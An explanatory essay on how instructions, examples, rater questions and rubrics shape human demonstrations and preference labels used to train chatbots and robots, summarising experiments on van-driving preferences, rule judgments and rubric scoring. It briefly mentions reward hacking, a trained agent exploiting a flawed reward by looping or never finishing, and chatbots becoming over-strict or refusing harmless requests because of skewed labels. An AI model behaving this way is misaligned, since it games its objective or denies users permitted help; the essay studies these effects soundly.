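A demonstrator who copies an example may lack other ideas or may think the employer wants more of the same. A psychology experiment helps to separate these explanations. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, gave students 20 minutes to draw new creatures for an imaginary planet. About half first spent 90 seconds looking at three examples, all with four legs, antennae and a tail. Of the creatures these students drew, 37% had tails and 17% had antennae, compared with 15% and 5% for students who saw no examples. Students in both groups drew about three creatures each, so the examples changed what they drew but did not increase how many they drew.

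In a later experiment, the researchers told some students to make their creatures very different from the examples, but these students copied just as much. Students told to imitate the examples copied more, so people can follow such a request, but much of the copying was unintentional. This supports the explanation that examples act as memory cues, so adding "be original" to an instruction sheet may accomplish little. More specific warnings may work better. In 2005, Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg showed people flawed product designs and told some of them to avoid the flaws. Those who were warned produced designs no closer to the examples than those of people who had seen no examples.

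Examples can also suggest a theme. Marsh, Bink and Hicks used examples whose shared features all related to hostility, and participants gave their creations hostile features that none of the examples had. Unscrambling mildly hostile sentences had a similar effect. A search for repeated words, like the one Parmar and colleagues ran, would miss this kind of influence. If every example on an instruction sheet shows a chatbot refusing a request, demonstrators might write warier replies to harmless requests without reusing any phrases from the examples.

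Some evidence suggests that examples make other ideas harder to remember. When people memorize a list and then receive some of its items as hints, they usually recall fewer of the remaining items than people who get no hints. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reviews research on this effect, which also occurs when people draw on general knowledge. But hints can help when people can't easily bring to mind the setting in which they learned the list, for example after two days. We can't predict which effect would be stronger for a demonstrator, whose task is not to recall a list.

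A dataset can become narrower even while each person's work improves. Oppenheimer and Patterson (2025), in *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, asked students to list uses for an umbrella or a shield in three minutes, with or without Google. A search for umbrella uses led straight to a page with ten suggestions, and students with Google listed an average of 9.7 uses, compared with 7.8 for the others. But when the researchers pooled the answers of randomly chosen students, groups of nine or more produced a wider range of uses without Google than with it. Many of the students with Google had evidently read the same suggestions, and 13 of the 68 gave the same first three uses in the same order.

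Demonstrators all read the same instruction sheet, so its examples can make their replies more alike. A developer who reviews demonstrations one at a time may miss this and conclude that the examples are working, because each reply is better than before.

### When examples help

Examples clearly help when a task has a right answer. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) asked 864 people to outline the instruments in images of surgery. The participants worked for four professional labeling companies or through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person received one of three sets of instructions: a minimal text of 168 words, a longer text of 446 words that covered unusual cases, or an illustrated version with 961 words. Four people from each of these five providers outlined each of the 234 images under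 each set of instructions, producing 14,040 annotated images.

The researchers compared each outline with an expert reference. They counted a severe error when someone's annotation did not overlap an instrument in the image. The longer text didn't reduce these errors, although professional annotators had said in a survey that detailed descriptions help. The illustrated instructions reduced severe errors at all five providers, by 14% to 52% compared with the longer text. Most of the improvement was on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. Once people had found an instrument, the pictures did not significantly change how accurately they outlined it.

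The illustrated version also had more than twice as many words as the longer text-only version, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. The pictures are still the most likely cause, because increasing the text from 168 to 446 words had brought no improvement. The choice of annotators mattered even more than the instructions. With other factors held constant, a professional's odds of making a severe error were about a tenth of a Mechanical Turk worker's.

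Agreement is a sign of success in this task because the instrument has only one true outline, whereas in the creature task it meant that people had missed other possibilities. Many demonstration tasks have features of both. A paraphrase, for example, either keeps the meaning of the original sentence or doesn't, but many different sentences can keep it. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, asked online workers to paraphrase 20 questions about university courses and varied the examples they saw. The study's diversity score measures how many of the short word sequences in a correct paraphrase are absent from the original, so a higher score means more rewording.

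| Examples in the instructions | Correct paraphrases | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 63 |
| Two that changed only individual words | 90% | 55 |
| One that changed only words, one that changed sentence structure | 89% | 58 |
| Two that changed both words and structure | 74% | 68 |

Workers who saw simple examples made significantly fewer mistakes and were significantly less inventive than those who saw adventurous ones. Workers who saw adventurous examples were also less accurate than those who saw none, though this difference may be due to chance, as Jiang and colleagues suspected. The results suggest that the range of the examples matters as much as whether there are any. Changing the bonus had less effect than changing the examples. Workers who saw adventurous examples normally earned a bonus for matching another worker's sentence, and paying them for an original sentence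 instead barely changed their accuracy or inventiveness.

Writing replies for a chatbot resembles paraphrasing in this respect. In the earlier example of a letter to a landlord, inventing facts is wrong, and an example could teach demonstrators to leave a blank for a missing date. How long the letter should be, how firm it should sound and whether the chatbot should first ask a question are open choices. But a complete example shows one answer to all of these at once. A demonstrator may learn to leave the date blank and also copy the three polite paragraphs around it.

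### Recent work on chatbots and robots

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given different versions of the same instructions to people who write model replies. Some researchers do publish the instructions their writers saw. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark of errors by models that handle images and text, includes the writers' guidelines, so others could repeat the task with different wording.

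The closest thing to a wording experiment on demonstrations of physical or on-screen actions dates from 2016. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, reposted in 2026), 60 online participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some read "The reward is at location X", while others read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X". On trials where a path could rule out the other two goals early, participants who had to show the goal took such a path 1.8 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who only had to reach it.

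In a second experiment, some colored tiles were safe and others carried a points penalty. People who knew that someone would learn from their route wandered across different safe colors and doubled back to make their meaning clear. They won as many points as people who didn't know this, and an algorithm that infers goals from behavior learned the value of the tiles better from their routes. The effect can't be attributed to wording alone, because in both experiments the people who had to teach also earned a bonus that depended on how well their partner did. But the results show that "do this task" and "show how to do this task" can produce different demonstrations from equally capable people.

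Developers who collect robot data give written instructions to *teleoperators*, the people who steer robots remotely. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026), a test of how well robots handle parts such as sliders and wires, lists some of these instructions. Operators had to move efficiently, keep moving, finish most tasks within 20 seconds and stop as soon as the task was complete. They also had to push sliders with the robot's grippers closed. The instructions deliberately narrowed the demonstrations to prevent unpredictable behavior in the trained robot. The developers also collected several hundred demonstrations that began in positions where earlier robots had got stuck, which operators would have had little reason to produce unprompted.

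There are good reasons to want consistent demonstrations. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which introduces a large collection of first-person videos of skilled work, cites a 2021 study in which a robot trained on 300 demonstrations from six operators of varying skill was less successful than one trained on 200 from a single experienced operator. Skill and consistency both differed between these datasets, so it's unclear from the study which mattered more. Too much uniformity may also be a problem. According to *FieldGen* (2025), which describes a way to generate robot data automatically, tired operators unconsciously settle into stereotyped movements that provide too little variety to train a robust robot. A rule such as "be efficient" could plausibly make this worse, but nobody seems to have compared operators with and without it.

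Researchers have instead tested the equipment. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, found that people provided cleaner data when they moved a robot's arm by hand than when they used either of two kinds of remote controller. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), beginners steered a robot hand using different on-screen pictures of it. They succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts when the picture emphasized the thumb and index finger, but in only 320 when it showed the hand's real shape. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, doesn't include the wording of instructions among the three main influences it lists on demonstrations: the control interface, the diversity of scenes, tasks and operators, and the data that the system records.

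Researchers may show operators an example without testing its effect. In the user study for *CIVIL* (2025), a method that lets people explain their reasons while demonstrating a task, all participants first watched a video of an expert. The study therefore can't show whether the video helped them, narrowed what they tried, or both. In *PlayPolicy* (2026), operators handled objects through the robot without a set goal, and the robot learned from their play. No task name could influence the operators, but they still had to decide for themselves what counted as play.

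## The question raters are asked

Demonstrators have to think of the behavior themselves, while raters have to interpret a question about it. The developer then has to guess how raters turned their view of the behavior into an answer. Two research teams have tested how much the question matters by showing people the same behavior and asking different questions about it. One used short drives in a simple computer game, and the other used photographs and online comments.

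### Two ways to judge the same drive

In the game, a delivery van crosses a town laid out as a grid. Each move costs 1 point, collecting a coin earns 1, and reaching the destination earns 50 and ends the game. A rater looks at two short drives and picks one. The researchers wrote the scoring rules and taught them to the raters, so unlike chatbot developers, they know what their raters are supposed to value.

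One way to choose is to compare the points each drive earned. Researchers call this sum the *partial return*, because it leaves out whatever happens after the drive ends. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the points for three moves, then

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + r₃.

Another way is to ask how far each drive fell short of the best possible play. This shortfall is the drive's *regret*. Write V(s) for the highest total the van can still earn from position s. When nothing in the game depends on chance,

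regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)).

A perfect drive has a regret of zero, and every mistake adds to it.

A learning algorithm also needs a *preference model*, an assumed formula for how a person's values turn into a choice. Both versions use the logistic function σ from OpenAI's reward model:

- **Partial return:** P(A preferred to B) = σ(partial return of A − partial return of B)
- **Regret:** P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

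Suppose the van starts four moves from the destination and the shortest route has no coins. Its best possible total is then 50 − 4 = 46. On path A, it makes three moves, picks up a coin and ends five moves away. On path B, it makes three moves straight toward the destination and ends one move away.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −3 |
| Most it can still earn afterwards | 45 | 49 |
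| Best possible final total | 43 | 46 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

Raters who judge by partial return choose A with probability σ(1), or about 0.73, while those who judge by regret choose B with probability σ(3), or about 0.95. The same conflict arises with the letter to the landlord, where a clarifying question gives the tenant nothing yet but may be the best response.

Most people would probably pick path B. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) collected people's choices in this game and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. Most developers of such algorithms still use partial return, partly because it is simpler to work with. *PrefO2O* (2026), a recent method for training agents from comparisons, uses it, and *SP3O* (2026), another such method, notes that most existing work does too. *Repairing Reward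 Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) is an exception. It simulates human answers by comparing whole episodes, because real people don't judge short segments by their partial return. If two episodes start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance, partial return and regret always rank them the same way.

### When the formula and the rater disagree

A developer who assumes that raters judge by partial return will misinterpret raters who judge by regret. If 95% of them choose path B, the algorithm will estimate that B earned about 3 points more than A, when it earned 1 point less.

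In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what such an algorithm learns. Ideally, it gives the best available move a score of zero and every other move a negative score equal in size to its regret. A van that maximizes these scores still drives perfectly, so the misreading can be harmless. This may be why partial return works well in practice despite describing people badly. But small errors in the learned scores can cause problems. If the scores for the moves in a loop around the block add up to slightly more than zero, the van can keep raising its total by circling forever.

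Raters who do go by partial return cause a different problem. Suppose the developer adds 2 points to every move, so that each move earns a point instead of losing one. Paths A and B both gain 6 points, the gap between them stays at 1, and the formula predicts the same choices. But a van that earns a point for every move can keep raising its score by never arriving. The algorithm can't distinguish the two scoring rules by comparing equally long drives, so even if raters answer exactly as the formula predicts, their answers may not contain enough information to learn from. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that regret doesn't have this weakness, because changing which moves are best also changes which drives have more regret.

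For chatbots, the choice between the partial-return and regret formulas usually makes little difference, because developers treat each reply as a single complete move. Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that the standard training method follows from either formula. In a longer conversation, the partial-return reading treats a reply's score as the value of that reply alone, while the regret reading assumes the score already includes the reply's effect on later turns. How a rater interprets the question therefore matters more when a model has to plan over many steps.

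### Changing one sentence

Knox and colleagues suspected in 2022 that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the interface can influence which they judge. Several of the same researchers tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025; revised journal version 2026). They asked whether developers could bring people's judgments closer to the formula instead of adjusting the formula to fit people.

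In the experiment on wording, participants first learned the game by driving the van themselves. The full rules also included brick roads that cost 2 points per move, roadblocks, and sheep that ended the game with a loss of 50. Each person then compared 50 pairs of drives. Both drives in a pair began on the same square, and most lasted three moves. Nine people answered each of three questions about the same set of pairs:

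- "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral question.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage people to use partial return.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage them to use regret.

Under the neutral question, 54.8% of choices went to the drive with the higher partial return, and 69.9% went to the drive with the lower regret. The question about immediate outcomes raised the share for higher partial return to 65.2%, a statistically significant increase. The question about decision-making left the share for lower regret almost unchanged, at 68.7%. People already favored the lower-regret drive under the neutral question, so there was less room for an increase.

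Even the successful question had a limited effect. Under all three questions, answers still depended partly on how well placed the van was at the end of the drive, which someone judging only immediate outcomes should have ignored.

The sample was also small. Each group had only nine people, who together gave more than 430 usable answers, and the significance tests counted each answer separately. A few people with unusual habits could have had a large influence. The researchers also removed 33 of the 60 people they recruited, for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. One reason for removal was choosing a drive that ended at a sheep over one that didn't. That choice was an answer to the question under test, so the question's wording could have affected who stayed in the sample.

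The experiment tested only one phrase for each purpose, which the researchers chose by ranked vote from several they had proposed. The rejected phrases included "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?" and "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" Either might have worked better. The second makes it explicit that partial return ignores whatever happens after the path, while people asked about "immediate outcomes" have to decide how immediate an outcome must be.

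### An unintended effect

A follow-up experiment showed that the effect of a phrase is hard to predict. The researchers added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel chosen at random. Entering a tunnel was a good decision when the van was far from its destination and a bad one when it was close, but a bad decision could still turn out well.

Chance separates two measures that were equivalent in the original game. Regret now has to judge each move by its expected result, before anyone knows where the van will come out. For a move a from position s, it is V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the average total the van would earn by making that move and playing perfectly afterwards. The regret of a drive is the sum over its moves. The other measure, *change in expected return*, counts what actually happened:

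change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start).

Buying a lottery ticket is normally a bad decision. Judged by regret, it remains one even if the ticket wins, but the winner's change in expected return is positive.

Ten people answered each question in this version. To encourage people to judge by change in expected return, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Agreement with that measure rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%, which could easily be chance. But a test based on the predicted probability of each choice showed that the answers fitted regret significantly better than answers to the neutral question did. The question about decision-making was meant to shift people toward regret but didn't do so significantly, and the share of choices that matched regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%.

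The words "to start with" may have made people think of each drive as the beginning of a plan. Or the unintended result may have been a fluke, since the groups were small and the researchers found it outside their planned comparisons. Either way, the researchers didn't predict what the wording would do, even though they had thought about it carefully.

### What the algorithm learned from the answers

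Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then checked whether the different questions led to better driving. They split each group's answers into training sets of various sizes and learned a scoring rule from each. They counted a rule as near-optimal if a van following it closed more than 90% of the gap between random and perfect driving.

When the algorithm used the matching formula in the original game, both steered groups produced near-optimal rules more often than the neutral group did. In the version with tunnels, the question about which path to start with also helped, but the question about decision-making had mixed results. The researchers judged these results by comparing curves on a graph, without a significance test.

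The benefit of the decision-making question in the original game is puzzling, because the question didn't make people's answers match regret more often. It may have changed a few especially informative answers. With nine people per group, the benefit could also be due to who happened to be in each group.

The experiment shows that a question can change people's answers, but not that it can change which options they consider. The question could have widened the set of drives that raters considered, because to judge whether a drive reflects good decision-making, a person has to compare it with a better drive that isn't on the screen. But the researchers recorded only people's choices and didn't ask what else they had imagined. Someone could think of the same alternatives under every question and still honestly say that path A has the better immediate outcomes and path B the better decisions.

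### Stronger ways to influence raters

Two other methods had larger effects than a new question. The table shows how often people chose the drive that the intended formula favored.

| Method | Partial return: neutral group | Partial return: steered group | Regret: neutral group | Regret: steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Numbers on the screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
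| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |

In the experiment with numbers on the screen, each group of about 40 people answered "Which shows better behavior?" Some also saw each drive's score, its partial return. Others saw its regret, labeled "opportunity cost", and the best total the van could have earned from the start. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but their choices shifted strongly toward whichever measure they saw.

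Showing people a drive's regret may have helped them account for options they would otherwise have forgotten. It told them how much better the van could have done, so they didn't have to find the better route themselves. This would have helped if people in the neutral group wanted to reward good driving but often failed to spot the best route. However, the partial-return display had an even larger effect without giving any information about other routes, so people may simply have used whatever number they were shown. Developers couldn't copy this method because it requires the correct scoring rule, which the raters' answers are supposed to reveal.

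Training is more practical. Ten people in each steered group learned to calculate one of the measures. They practiced on sample pairs with feedback, and the researchers told them which reasons to ignore. The final question also changed, so that people trained on partial return, for example, had to say which path had "the highest score so far". The result therefore reflects both training and wording. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the neutral group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret.

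To see whether the lesson carried over, the researchers trained other people on the van game and then asked them about a spaceship game with different scoring. Training in partial return still worked well, but training in regret had no effect on how often people's choices matched regret. People trained in regret found it harder to stay focused and felt less able to calculate the measure. The researchers suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a second game tired them. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead, since people in the neutral groups already came fairly close to it without calculating.

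Raters didn't necessarily agree with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained on the van game rated their agreement with regret at 6.3 on average and with partial return at 4.2. Developers can therefore get people to apply a rule consistently without persuading them it is right, which raises the question of when such steering is legitimate.

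Training people to use partial return also led to worse driving in the original game. The algorithm found near-optimal rules less often from their answers than from the neutral group's, even though the trained group followed the formula much more closely. The likely reason is the problem with adding points to every move. The randomly generated pairs included too few comparisons between a drive that ended early at the destination and one that kept going. The results improved when the researchers added 50 such comparisons with computer-generated answers.

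### Features of an object and violations of a rule

The van questions asked for different things, so it isn't surprising that some answers changed. A second study used questions that should logically lead to the same result. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple rules, each banning anything that had at least one of three features:

| Setting | Banned features |
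|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

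Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments. In one condition, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered yes or no to whether each feature was present, without being told about a rule. The researchers applied the rule themselves, counting a violation if a person had said yes to any feature. In the other condition, people read the rule, said whether the photograph or comment broke it, and marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people judged each item in each condition, and nobody took part in both conditions for the same setting.

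The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The larger gaps can reverse a majority. If 60% of people give feature answers that amount to a violation for a meal, but only 42% say the meal breaks the rule, the school's decision depends on which question it asked.

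Much of the difference came from close calls, where people can easily disagree about, for example, how short a skirt has to be to count as "short". When the researchers tested each object separately, they found a significant difference for 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments. Among meals where at least a fifth of people had disagreed about the features, the figure was 63%. The researchers deliberately chose objects that arguably had at least one banned feature, so the differences would probably have been smaller for photographs and comments with no plausible violation.

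### Testing the obvious objection

People who read the rule also learned what the judgment was for, which might explain the difference. An outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may not show much for a night out. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third condition in which they asked the same feature questions but also told people the purpose, such as finding out whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting" or whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome".

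The gap remained in all four settings. For meals and dogs, the extra context made no significant difference to the feature answers. For comments, it increased the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%. This largely rules out lack of context as the explanation for the gap, although people in the third condition still didn't know that a single yes would count as a violation.

The researchers also checked whether the word "violation" had made people reluctant to report one. Asking instead whether an object complied with the rule made no significant difference. The order in which people judged the rule and the features also made no significant difference, even though a 1970 study by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan had found that jurors were less likely to convict if they first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act. Both checks used only part of the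 data, so they could have missed small effects.

Some of the gap may arise because people who are asked about several features have more chances to make a mistake than people who answer a single question about the rule. If each person has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting each of three features, independently of the others, about 27% of people will report at least one feature that isn't there, and the researchers' calculation will count all of them as seeing a violation. Yet people who read the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, which the extra chances for error can't explain. They may have been trying to justify a verdict they had already given, but the check on question order is evidence against that.

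Balagopalan and colleagues think people may want stronger evidence before they judge that something breaks a rule. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is harmless in a description, but the owner could lose an apartment if the building bans large dogs. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by varying the consequences of a violation. They also recruited people for the different conditions in successive batches instead of assigning each person at random, although controlling for age and gender didn't remove the effect.

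The wording in this study apparently changed how much evidence people needed before saying yes to a feature. The study gives little reason to think the wording changed which features came to mind. Everyone saw the same three features and had to answer yes or no to each, so people in the rule condition couldn't have overlooked one entirely. They also judged one object at a time, so they had no alternative behaviors to think of.

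### How the difference reaches a trained model

The researchers trained models to classify images and text using one set of labels or the other, then tested the models on new objects. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the judgments of people who had read the rule. Models trained on feature answers were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

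For comments, switching from feature labels to rule labels improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5%. Keeping the feature labels and using a larger model improved accuracy by only 2.1%. These were older, specialized models, and their ranking changed with the random settings at the start of training, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. But a more capable model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because it could learn to predict feature answers perfectly and still report too many violations.

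The test also assumes that people's direct judgments of the rule are the right target, which makes sense for a system meant to reproduce those judgments. But a school that wanted a strict count of fried meals might prefer the feature answers, and then the models trained on rule judgments would be the ones making mistakes. The experiment shows that the two kinds of label aren't interchangeable, but which is better depends on what the developer wants to automate.

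OpenAI replaced its question about "potentially harmful" replies with narrower feature questions of this kind. If raters behave like the people in this study, a rater who answers yes when asked whether a reply denigrates a protected class might still find the reply acceptable. A developer who counts every yes as a violation could train a chatbot to be stricter than its raters about borderline replies.

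Because of this risk, Balagopalan and colleagues asked dataset makers to publish the questions they ask labelers and to warn users when a model was trained on feature labels. Three years later, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onward and concluded that companies still disclose too little about human feedback for people with different values to evaluate the resulting systems properly.

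## Names of criteria and the wording of rubrics

Even when a developer keeps the whole question fixed, they may not know what raters are judging, because that depends heavily on the name of the criterion. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have just failed their driving test for the third time. One reply lists the most common reasons for failing. Another reassures them that many good drivers needed several attempts. A third sets out a four-week practice plan. All three are helpful, so a rater could prefer the informative list, the supportive reassurance or the actionable plan and still be using the word "helpful" correctly.

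If 100 raters compare the list with the reassurance, 65 might take "helpful" to mean giving useful information and choose the list, while the other 35 take it to mean making the user feel better and choose the reassurance. A reward model that fitted these votes exactly would score the list 0.62 above the reassurance. It would learn the same difference if all 100 raters understood the word the same way but found the choice hard, and each had a 65% chance of choosing the list. Raters might settle a hard choice by reading more carefully, but that can't resolve a disagreement about what "helpful" means.

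Raters who understand "helpfulness" differently can still agree on easy comparisons. Whichever meaning they have in mind, any of the three replies is better than one that mocks the user. A developer who tests the question mostly on such pairs will see almost perfect agreement and no sign that raters are judging different constructs.

### How much raters decide for themselves

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the term *alignment discretion* for the freedom to decide which behavior counts as better. They borrow the idea from law, where judges must apply general principles to unforeseen cases and weigh conflicting principles. To measure this freedom, they examined two public datasets of human choices between replies: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University.

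They started with 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, which collected principles for chatbots from the public. For each pair of replies, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which reply fitted each principle better, or whether neither did. They counted a conflict if two principles favored different replies, and a consensus if at least one principle favored a reply and none favored the other.

The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, so a rater following all 21 would have had to decide which mattered more. Human raters also often chose against a consensus among the principles, 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data. In the PKU data, the figure was 14.4% when choosing the better reply overall, 14.0% when choosing the safer one and 20.0% when choosing the more helpful one.

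Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The raters had not worked from these principles, and a "consensus" could consist of one principle favoring a reply while the other 20 favored neither. The consensus also depended on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle. When GPT-4o chose between the replies itself, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 9.3% of the time on Anthropic's data. The 28.9% therefore measures how often raters' idea of "better" differed from one model's interpretation of principles that someone else wrote. That is still a lot of disagreement over a word that training treats as having one meaning.

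The conflicts also show what raters cared about. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a weight, like a chess rating. The difference between two weights predicts which principle raters will side with. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. One would hope for this ranking in data about harm, but no principle won every conflict.

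Changing the name of the criterion changed the ranking of principles. In the PKU data, the ranking implied by people's overall choices ordered 25.6% of pairs differently from the "more helpful" ranking and 32.1% differently from the "safer" ranking. People may have taken "better" to mean something closer to "more helpful" than to "safer", but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

Reward models trained on the human choices in Anthropic's data learned a ranking similar to the raters', differing on 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles. Training two chatbots with such reward models didn't bring their rankings closer to the raters'. However, the researchers tested the chatbots by asking them to choose between replies, and a chatbot might follow a ranking when writing replies but not when judging them.

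A longer list of principles would not remove the need for discretion. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs of responses where no principle favors either one, but it probably creates more conflicts between principles. Making the principles more specific reduces those conflicts but leaves more pairs that no principle covers.

### One task under four guidelines

How much raters' backgrounds matter can depend on how the task is defined. Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (2022), a study of the automatic search for arguments in text. In the study, 1,013 Americans labeled 600 sentences from the web, half about cloning and half about the minimum wage. They were split almost equally into four groups: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person read one of four guidelines, chosen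 at random, and labeled about ten sentences. Every sentence received 16 labels, one from each group under each guideline.

The guidelines came from four earlier research projects with very similar goals, and the researchers adapted them to the same sentences.

| What people had to find | What counted | Significant differences in labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | An opinionated statement, whatever its bearing on the topic | None by politics, gender or age |
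| Claims about the topic | A statement that clearly supports or contests the topic | Politics and gender |
| Arguments | Evidence or reasoning for or against the topic | Politics, gender and age |
| Evidence | Evidence that clearly supports or contests the topic | Politics, gender and age |

Conservative men accepted more sentences than the other groups did under every guideline except the one for claims in general, plausibly because people can recognize an opinion without taking a side, but their own views affect whether they think a statement supports a higher minimum wage. The researchers had expected something like this, because people often judge an argument by how they feel about its conclusion. They didn't test this explanation directly.

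Under the guideline for claims in general, the groups accepted about the same share of sentences but often accepted different ones. The guideline for arguments produced the steadiest agreement between groups on individual sentences, even though the shares they accepted differed significantly. A developer who wanted groups to accept equal shares would therefore choose a different guideline from one who wanted them to label individual sentences consistently.

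The definitions also affected trained models. Jakobsen and colleagues trained the language model BERT on each group's labels for one topic and tested it on every group's labels for the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.71 with the argument guideline and 0.48 with the evidence guideline. The scoring method may explain part of this gap, because this kind of score tends to be lower when the thing to find is rarer, and people accepted the fewest sentences under the evidence guideline.

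The experiment can't show which words caused the differences, because whole guidelines changed at once, including their examples and answer options. The researchers argue that the strictness of the guidelines doesn't explain the differences between groups. Their measures of agreement and model performance support this, but they concede that strictness might explain the share of sentences people accepted. The two strictest guidelines were also the only ones that produced differences by age.

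### A rubric is a closed question

Developers often try to reduce ambiguity by replacing a criterion's name with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with descriptions of what earns each score. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward for training:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + wₖsₖ

s₁ is the reply's score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and so on for all k criteria. A quality that nobody listed has no term in the sum, so it can't change the reward. A rubric is therefore a closed question, and it is stricter than most survey questions because survey respondents can sometimes volunteer an answer that isn't listed.

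The letter to the landlord shows what can go wrong. Suppose the user has not said when the heating failed. One reply is a finished letter with invented dates, and the other leaves blanks for the user to fill in. A rater scores both with a four-item rubric, using the formula from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). An item earns its full weight if the reply meets it and half if the reply partly meets it. The score is the total divided by the sum of the positive weights.

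| Item | Weight | Invented dates | Blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the heating problem | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Demands a repair by a specific date | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Is polite but firm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tells the landlord what the tenant will do next | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score** | | **13/13 = 1.00** | **11/13 = 0.85** |

The letter with blanks scores lower because the rubric has no criterion for its main virtue, not making things up. A rater may notice the invented dates but has nowhere to record them. If the rubric also included "States facts the user did not provide" with a weight of −5, the finished letter's score would fall to 8/13, or 0.62, and the letter with blanks would score higher.

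Replacing an open question with a rubric makes scores depend less on what raters think of and more on what the rubric's author thought of. This can help, because an expert author with time to think may remind raters of points they would have missed. But if the author overlooks something, every rater's score will leave it out.

Sharma and colleagues took great care to avoid such omissions when they built a test for AI systems that write research reports. The test has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, about 26 per task. One expert drafted each task and its rubric, another reviewed them, and a third made final changes. The criteria cover things a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Some criteria subtract points for errors or padding.

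Even so, longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's systems tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. The researchers suggest this is because longer reports cover more of the criteria, though they couldn't rule out that the scoring models were biased toward length. When most rubric items reward including something, writing more is a good strategy unless other items penalize length.

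### Few tests with people

Very few recent experiments have tested how changes to a rubric affect human raters. The closest is part of *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the freelancing company Upwork. They used a language model to write four paraphrases of each instruction for judging text. In one version, for example, the judge decides whether a reply is understandable, and in another, whether it is clear and easy to comprehend. Ten experienced freelancers then judged 650 items under the different versions, with at least three judging each item.

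The freelancers' agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Two other statistics gave 0.71 and 0.63. Subasic and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines reduced agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, even though annotators confirmed that the versions described the same task. A faithful paraphrase therefore seems to have a modest effect on people. Some of the disagreement in these figures may also be unrelated to wording.

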